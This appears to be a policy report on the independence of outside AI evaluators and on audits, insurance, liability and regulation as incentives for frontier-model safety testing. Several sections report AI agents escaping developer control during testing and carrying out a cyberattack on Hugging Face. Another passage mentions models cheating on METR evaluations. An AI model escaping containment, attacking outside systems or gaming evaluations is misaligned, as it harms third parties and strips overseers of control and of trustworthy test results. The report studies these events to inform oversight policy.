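OpenAI denies that it fired three safety researchers as punishment for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company calls the alleged misconduct a "breach of trust" but gives no specifics.

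Outsiders can't decide between these accounts, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they haven't seen it. A developer must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may avoid them all. Von Arx says outside researchers rely on staff to tell them what they have overlooked. Without that help, an evaluator could have every document it asked for and still not know which ones to read.

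Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR about six weeks later, but the assessment is smaller than METR wanted.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such arrangements distort reports comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required polluting factories to hire and pay private auditors, who measured the pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative in a two-year experiment, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

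The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants to continue under the old system. They randomly assigned auditors to the other half and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the legal limit, as you would expect if auditors had invented them. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

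The rules made the difference, not the choice of auditors, since auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. Those plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because their managers expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. This matters for AI because central payment would be the easiest of the three to copy. Donors already fund METR with money that developers don't control.

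Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney. Only a few organisations can assess whether an AI agent might escape its developer's control. Evaluators also specialise, so a biosecurity group such as SecureBio can't do the work of a cybersecurity team. A neutral body could still choose at random among three or four qualified groups for each subject, which would at least stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

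Repeat measurements would be the hardest to copy. In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with the same legal limit. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. If two evaluators reported those two figures, a checker couldn't infer that either had been dishonest. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could also choose an easier test, stop earlier or write a milder summary without inventing a number.

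A checker could still repeat parts of the work. It could run the same attack on a cyber range, confirm that the tested version was the one the developer released, or read a random sample of transcripts to see whether the evaluator described them fairly. But the checker would also need access, and might need the kind of backing that Gujarat's engineers had from a regulator when they asked to enter a plant.

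### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, Moody's was charging the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. S&P made the same switch in 1974.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards, they rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those with higher expected fees. Since Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the borrowers' finances can't easily explain the change.

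Competition among agencies may make this worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). In industries where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed this in 2015, arguing that the industries where Fitch had grown differed in other ways. They found no effect once they accounted for those differences. The evidence on competition is therefore weaker than the evidence on who pays.

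Choosing among evaluators can distort results even if all of them are honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp explained this for bond ratings in 2009. Suppose a product deserves a score of 7, and three honest evaluators are each equally likely to give it 6, 7 or 8. If the seller sees all three scores and publishes only the highest, the published score will average about 7.7. If the product is harder to judge, so that each evaluator is equally likely to give it 4, 7 or 10, the average published score rises to 9.

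This problem could be serious because frontier models are hard to judge. For it to arise, the developer would have to see several results and hide some, which it could do if its contracts let it block publication. Anthropic's terms for METR prevent this by letting METR publish whatever it finds, but Anthropic's terms for the lowest tier don't.

AI evaluations also differ from credit ratings. A credit rating is a single grade that many investors have to rely on, and some institutions can buy only bonds above a certain grade. Developers don't need a comparable score to sell their models, so they have less reason to shop for a good score. They would have more reason if a law or an insurer began to require a passing grade.

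A rating agency with different customers can also improve its competitors' ratings. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings became more accurate after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to rate the same companies. An evaluator such as METR could have a similar effect on evaluators paid by developers if both study the same models and readers can compare their reports.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

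Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. The month before, Enron had cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million. Andersen had approved the accounts for all four years.

Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen as a firm might have been able to risk upsetting Enron, because these fees were only around 0.6 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it far more. At a meeting in February 2001, they discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

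Enron also influenced who examined its accounts. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained, Andersen removed him from Enron work in March 2001. This is a reason to worry about OpenAI's power to approve individual evaluators, even if it has never used that power against a critic.

Accenture, which was once part of the same organisation as Andersen, also earns only a tiny share of its revenue from any single AI developer. As with Enron, that share matters less than how much the evaluators' own managers would lose if the developer took its business elsewhere.

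One scandal doesn't show that consulting fees usually corrupt auditors. In a 2002 study of financially distressed American companies, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. The researchers thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of damage to their reputation might explain this.

Andersen's collapse shows both the strength and the limits of that fear. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002 after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save a firm that had employed about 85,000 people. The collapse gave other auditors a strong reason to avoid the same fate, but it came after Enron's investors had lost their money.

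### Reputation and published terms

METR has a strong reputational reason to report honestly. Its donors support it because they believe it is independent, so it might lose more by hiding a serious danger than by losing access to one developer. It has also criticised developers without losing access. After METR critically reviewed Anthropic's report on automated AI research, Anthropic let METR study the subject in more depth, and then gave it the widest access of any evaluator.

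This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic without being shut out. But Anthropic had a reason to keep an evaluator as well known as METR, and a new, little-known organisation would be easier to drop.

Reputation is also a slow check on evaluators when disasters are rare. If a careless evaluator approved 20 models, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none did, and the evaluator would then look as reliable as a careful one. Reputation works better for faults that show up soon after release, such as a safeguard that users quickly learn to bypass.

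Admitting several evaluators helps most when they examine the same question. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly work on different questions, so they cover more ground but can rarely correct one another. Apollo and METR overlap somewhat, because both look for misbehaviour during training. If they reached different conclusions, each would have a reason to explain its evidence.

Published terms let readers decide how much weight to give a report. In its report on four developers' internal agents, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR marked where its conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see, but said it hadn't reviewed whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private. Such statements can't replace the missing evidence, but an evaluator takes a larger risk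 by making a false statement than by staying silent.

For some narrow tests, technology can reduce the need for trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Google can't see the questions an outside evaluator puts to its model, so it can't train the model on them beforehand. This would suit a fixed set of questions about biology, but not an investigation that depends on reading internal records. Google can also still decline to take part.

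### What unpaid work does not cure

METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident, so they had no fee to lose, but they still depended on OpenAI for evidence. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI first planned for two days of work, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

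The investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

This is the clearest public evidence that an evaluator's wish to be invited back can affect its report, including the tone and emphasis, even when the developer pays nothing. Tone and emphasis matter to readers who see only the summary. The evidence doesn't show that METR and Redwood hid anything serious, and they admitted to a pressure that few evaluators would admit to. That is a reason to trust them more than an evaluator that claims to feel none.

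Evaluators' careers also tie them to developers. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for disclosing conflicts of interest, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation is employed at the time by the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this question misses people who have just left a developer or hope to join one. While METR was assessing Anthropic, a member of METR's team was discussing a job with the company. The answer to AEF-1's question was still "No", because discussing a job isn't employment.

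AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the developer it is evaluating, but doesn't expressly bar that competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI after taking investment from Anthropic in 2025. He found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Readers of Goodfire's report would still want to know about the investment, which could give it a reason to be harsh on OpenAI, and about OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire, which could give it a reason to be mild.

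Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how some of the billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to oil companies funding the groups that inspect them. The comparison is too strong for METR, which refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It fits better where a large donor would lose money if a report lowered an AI company's value.

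Bak-Coleman documents ties between evaluators and developers but doesn't show that they altered any findings. He applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, evaluators should at least disclose recent jobs and any current discussions about new ones. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and evaluators could easily adopt the same rule. A ban on recent employees would be much harder to adopt, because many of the people who understand how a frontier developer trains its models learned it by working for one.

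## Can liability and insurance make catastrophic risk worth testing for?

Liability and insurance could give a developer a reason to pay for tests that no customer asks for. If courts make the developer compensate the people its model harms, the developer will want insurance. The insurer estimates how likely a claim is and sets the premium accordingly. A test that shows the risk is low, or finds a fault the developer can fix, should lower the premium, and the saving helps pay for the test.

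Suppose a vendor's customer-service agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing £5 million of claims in a year. The expected loss is £100,000, and an insurer might charge £150,000 to cover that loss plus its own costs and profit. The vendor can spend £20,000 to run a test and fix what it finds, which halves the risk. If the insurer then halves the premium, the vendor saves £75,000 on its insurance, so it buys the test.

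But an insurer that can't tell tested agents from untested ones will charge the same £150,000 for both, so the vendor saves nothing by testing. Without insurance, testing would have cut the vendor's expected losses by £50,000. Insurance at a flat price can make companies less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to prevent this by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that skip precautions.

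### Policies for ordinary AI losses

A few insurers already sell AI-specific policies and test the systems they cover. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Under such a policy, the insurer and the customer agree beforehand how well the model should perform, and the insurer pays if the model falls short and causes a loss.

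ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests models before it offers cover and may turn down uses such as medical diagnosis or mental health. When Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that a model had to perform worse than Armilla had originally expected for a claim to succeed, so a single mistake would not be enough. A chatbot that fell from 95 per cent correct answers to 85 per cent could qualify, but an expensive error might not be covered if the chatbot was still right 95 per cent of the time.

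AIUC, which also has backing from the Lloyd's market, offers insurance alongside its AIUC-1 certificate, so it can use its test results to help set the price. Neither AIUC nor Armilla appears to publish its full policy terms, so it is hard to say how much money a good test result saves a customer.

Most AI losses don't fall under these policies. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent", meaning an ordinary policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. For example, Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) explains that an employer's existing policy for workplace claims may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool. An insurer that never asked about the tool can't have given the employer a discount for testing it, so although insurance pays the victims of most AI losses, it doesn't yet reward testing to prevent them.

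### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers have started to remove silent cover, which is cover for AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO published in January 2026. *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, also in National Law Review, reports that some insurers have written their own exclusions.

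| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
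| Berkley | Corporate liability | Any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI |
| Philadelphia | Technology errors and cyber | Content the customer creates for others with generative AI |
| Hamilton Select | Professional liability | Any claim involving the customer's use of generative AI |

Berkley's wording is broad enough to apply to a company that merely buys a product with AI in it. The ISO forms are narrower, but Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

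These documents show what insurers may exclude, but not how many policies contain an exclusion. According to *The coverage gap*, American International Group (AIG) told the Illinois insurance regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in autumn 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

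Exclusions could increase testing if customers replaced their silent cover with specialist policies that required tests. But exclusions could also leave customers uninsured, and a small company without insurance may not be able to pay its victims. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may use the exclusions, and to require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that sell to the state.

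### A $2 billion policy and a $100 billion accident

For catastrophes, the limits on insurance matter more than its price. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would apply to many of the disasters that evaluators of frontier models worry about. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He would like to sell them more insurance, but Trout also found that supply is limited, estimating that the most cover any company in any industry could assemble from several policies is about $20 billion.

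Suppose a developer worth $900 billion has managed to buy a policy with a $2 billion limit and no exclusions, and courts hold it liable for all the harm it causes. The developer uses the policy first and then its own assets:

| Harm | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims don't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $98 billion | $0 |
| $5 trillion | $2 billion | $900 billion | $4.1 trillion |

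The developer is judgement-proof (unable to pay for the full harm it might cause) only in the last case, but the insurer reaches its limit much sooner. A test that cut the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent would be worth $50 million a year to society. It would reduce the insurer's expected payments by only $1 million, so the insurer could offer only a small discount. The developer would save the other $49 million in expected losses it would otherwise pay itself.

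For the $5 trillion accident, the same test would be worth $2.5 billion a year to society, but it would still save the insurer only $1 million. An insurer has a financial reason to prevent any accident that would cost it $2 billion, but none to care whether the accident would cost the world $2 billion or $5 trillion. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point about developers, which have no added financial reason to prevent harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt them and exhaust their insurance.

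The $900 billion in the table is also optimistic. A developer's market value depends mostly on its expected future earnings, which a catastrophe would reduce. If the value fell by two-thirds before the victims collected, the developer could pay at most $300 billion.

### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Car insurers predict next year's claims from millions of past accidents, but no insurer has comparable records for catastrophes caused by AI, and a record from 2024 would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. Trout found that insurers have handled rare disasters fairly well when they knew about the risk. Life insurers had modelled pandemics before 2020 and coped with COVID-19, but insurers of business interruption had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no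 extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

One fault in a widely used model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of paying more than $200 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and the only risk is a fault that affects them all, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he worries about losses that hit many companies at once.

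Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. If criminals use several models and ordinary software to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model mattered. Proof is even harder for slow harms such as emotional dependence, where thousands of people may each suffer a little and not know why. Trout accepts that insurance can't do much about harms that courts struggle to attribute to anyone.

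### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout nevertheless argues that insurance could be most useful for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish developers for many ordinary faults. Earlier work, including his own, had treated developers' inability to pay large damages as the main reason to require insurance. His 2025 paper found that the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, while several start-ups might fail. The leading start-ups have since become much more valuable, which strengthens his conclusion that inability to pay isn't the main problem. He attributes more of the danger to the race for customers, overconfident managers and the weak incentive to fund safety research that also benefits rivals.

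An insurer could correct some of this because it doesn't gain when one developer overtakes another. It could require every developer it covers to run the same tests, so that none would fall behind by testing. It could also fund research they all use. Competing insurers would have less reason to fund that research, because a rival that hadn't paid for it could offer a lower premium to a developer it had made safer. Trout therefore favours a single specialist insurer.

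Trout doesn't expect a market for insuring AI catastrophes to appear without a law, and he thinks a badly designed law would achieve little. If many companies had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, insurers could exclude catastrophes and the largest developers could use captives, which are insurance companies they own. Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to each buy at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes. The insurers would need a strong credit rating and could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. Captives that cover only their owner would not qualify.

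Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expected premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the coverage limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and few or no insurers offering policies much above $500 million. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk in a joint association.

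At a premium rate of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A developer that earned a 10 per cent discount through testing would save $20 million a year, enough for about 20 outside evaluations at roughly $1 million each. The discount could be this large because most of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty, which good tests could reduce. The saving would still be too small to offset a long launch delay.

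Whether developers would earn such discounts depends on what the insurer can measure. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company. Trout replies that insurers could still charge more for larger operations and more sensitive uses, which would discourage reckless expansion. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that insurance would do nothing, but a premium based on size gives developers no reason to test. Trout also replies that insurers can make cover conditional on precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use two-step login. This second reply is more useful here because an insurer could require a sabotage test without knowing exactly how much the test reduces the risk.

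The insurer would also need courts to hold developers liable. If victims must prove negligence, a developer can often defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do. An insurer covering the whole industry might then prefer to keep common standards low, since a new and better test could make every developer that skipped it look careless. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because developers would pay whether or not they were careless.

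Trout says his employer, AIUC, did not fund the paper. He acknowledges that private insurers might weaken the case for building public expertise, but he thinks they could sometimes try out rules that governments later adopt.

### Nuclear power as a precedent

American power companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy insurance and promised government help with larger losses. Victims claim through the plant's operator even if a supplier caused the accident. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its plant ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's.

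Some evidence suggests that these insurers judged the danger better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But the 1981 study appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the premiums may have reflected it. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core meltdown, so either the insurers were too pessimistic or the reforms after Three Mile Island made plants much safer.

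*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules for frontier AI similar to those for nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The limit makes the risk insurable, but victims may not be compensated for losses above it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, caps liability at the insurance available to the industry. The cap is now about $16 billion, most of which operators would contribute together after an accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion.

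The comparison between nuclear and AI insurance is weakest on inspection. A nuclear plant stays in one place, changes slowly and has one operator, and radiation leaves physical evidence. An AI developer may change its model every few weeks, and millions of people may use it in ways the insurer never saw. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Nuclear insurers have always operated alongside a federal regulator, so their record doesn't show what insurance would achieve alone.

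### Weil's punitive damages

Some catastrophes would be too large for developers to compensate, so courts couldn't collect the money afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers for this risk earlier, after a smaller accident that came from the same kind of danger. The developer would pay punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation.

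Suppose a developer's methods create a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. The same methods create a 1 in 100 chance of a $50 million accident, such as a model escaping from a test and damaging another company's systems. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability rises by $100 million, which gives it a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the common cause.

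A developer could instead make the small accidents rarer without making the catastrophe less likely. In this example, cutting the chance of a small accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would save it $90 million in expected punitive damages. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would award higher punitive damages where reducing the risk of the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. An AI system's escape from a test would then lead to higher damages than a chatbot's libel, because better containment also guards against larger escapes.

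Courts would need estimates of catastrophic risk to apply such a formula, and *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* calls on researchers to do the preparatory work. Long-range evaluations would become evidence in court, which would give both sides a reason to pay for them. But experts disagree enormously about these probabilities. If the true chance of catastrophe were ten times the court's estimate, the damages would be a tenth of what they should be.

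American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. California and New York also don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so in those states the threat of punitive damages would put pressure on developers directly but give insurers no reason to demand tests.

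Weil accepts that his proposal fails for catastrophes that come without smaller warnings, and he concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability can't easily make one developer pay for pushing its rivals into a race. His critics Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. By February 2026, his package also included strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

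### California's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack was the kind of warning Weil has in mind. California sued OpenAI over it on 16 November 2026, in what Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes as the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

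OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was announced.

California wants a court to order safer practices, take away OpenAI's profits from the risky ones and impose penalties. It isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to the public. In a case about surgical mesh, California courts counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications individually and imposed penalties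 of about $302 million.

Insurers will have little part in California's case against OpenAI, because the state's insurance code bars them from covering penalties or restitution when the Attorney General sues over unfair competition. If California wins, a court order requiring secure test environments and better monitoring may change OpenAI's behaviour more than the penalties or restitution do. Such an order would be closer to regulation than to a system in which liability leads to insurance premiums and discounts.

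The suit could also affect what developers choose to find out. California's case relies on OpenAI's knowledge that its models were dangerous, and some of that knowledge came from testing. Developers might respond by testing more to prevent the next attack, or by avoiding creating records a prosecutor could use. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives personal liability cover over safety problems that staff had reported internally. Executives might then fix the problems sooner, or discourage staff from writing them down.

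Strict liability would make ignorance less useful to developers, because they would have to pay for harm regardless of what they had known. Florida's suit over the risks of ChatGPT includes a strict liability claim and seeks damages as well as penalties, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case concerns a product on sale to the public, so even if Florida wins, developers won't know whether strict liability also applies to a model that escapes before its release.

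## What would legal requirements, licensed evaluators and pooled funds change?

Compulsory audits address the lack of demand, because a law can make developers buy audits they wouldn't buy for their own benefit. Licences, pooled funds and checks on auditors mainly address biased or careless judgement. None of these measures directly increases the number of people who can do the work, although steady funding would help evaluators hire and train staff.

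### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use since 2025; signing is voluntary | Outside tests of models for severe risks, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | A yearly audit of each large developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | None required; the state will recognise qualified evaluators |
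| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | None required; certain auditors must register |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | None required |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Would create licensed evaluators |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Encourages companies to work with an outside auditor |

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, 2026). Each must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only its own staff use. The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan,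 *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

According to the law firm Akerman, auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a developer follows its own published framework. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises monthly sabotage tests and misses two fails on that point, while a rival that promises one test a year and runs it passes. The audit is also closer to commercial assurance than to long-range evaluation, since an auditor can confirm that a test took place without being able to design a better one.

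California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed New York among the states considering yearly third-party audits, so New York dropped the requirement before the law was final. The three laws otherwise share most of their definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). That would make it easy for California or New York to copy Illinois's audit clause, and for one audit to satisfy all three states.

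The European rules come closer to requiring actual tests. Developers that sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each severe risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has gone through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The developer appoints the evaluator. The AI Act itself requires that the most powerful models be evaluated, but not by outsiders, so a developer that refuses to sign can try to comply in another way.

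Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. OpenAI supports its provision on licensed evaluators, according to CNBC. In September Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December. The one-page White House Accord carries no penalty, so a company that signed it can drop its evaluator without breaking any law.

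A binding rule could make every developer wait for the same test, which neither the Accord nor a developer's own promise can do. In the earlier example, a two-week launch delay cost one developer $60 million, of which $50 million went to its rivals. If the rivals had to wait too, customers would have less reason to switch, and each developer would lose less by waiting. But the rule would have to apply before each release and to every serious competitor. Illinois requires one audit a year, and a state can't easily bind a company that does no business there.

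### How few audits New York City's law produced

New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, with discouraging results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched, much as a job seeker would, for the published audits and the notices that employers must give applicants. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, less than 5 per cent of employers in each case.

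These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that a manager's final say puts its tool outside the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

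Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the minimum acceptable level under the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been that fair. But an employer with a poor ratio could decide, after seeing it, that the law didn't apply, and publish nothing. The published audits would then make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

New York City did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

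Frontier developers would find it harder to escape notice in this way. Only a handful of companies exceed Illinois's revenue threshold, so a regulator can list them and notice a missing report. But each developer controls the content of the framework it is audited against, so the regulator could receive every audit on time and still learn little about the danger.

### Private regulators with a government licence

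In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private firms to work out how to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

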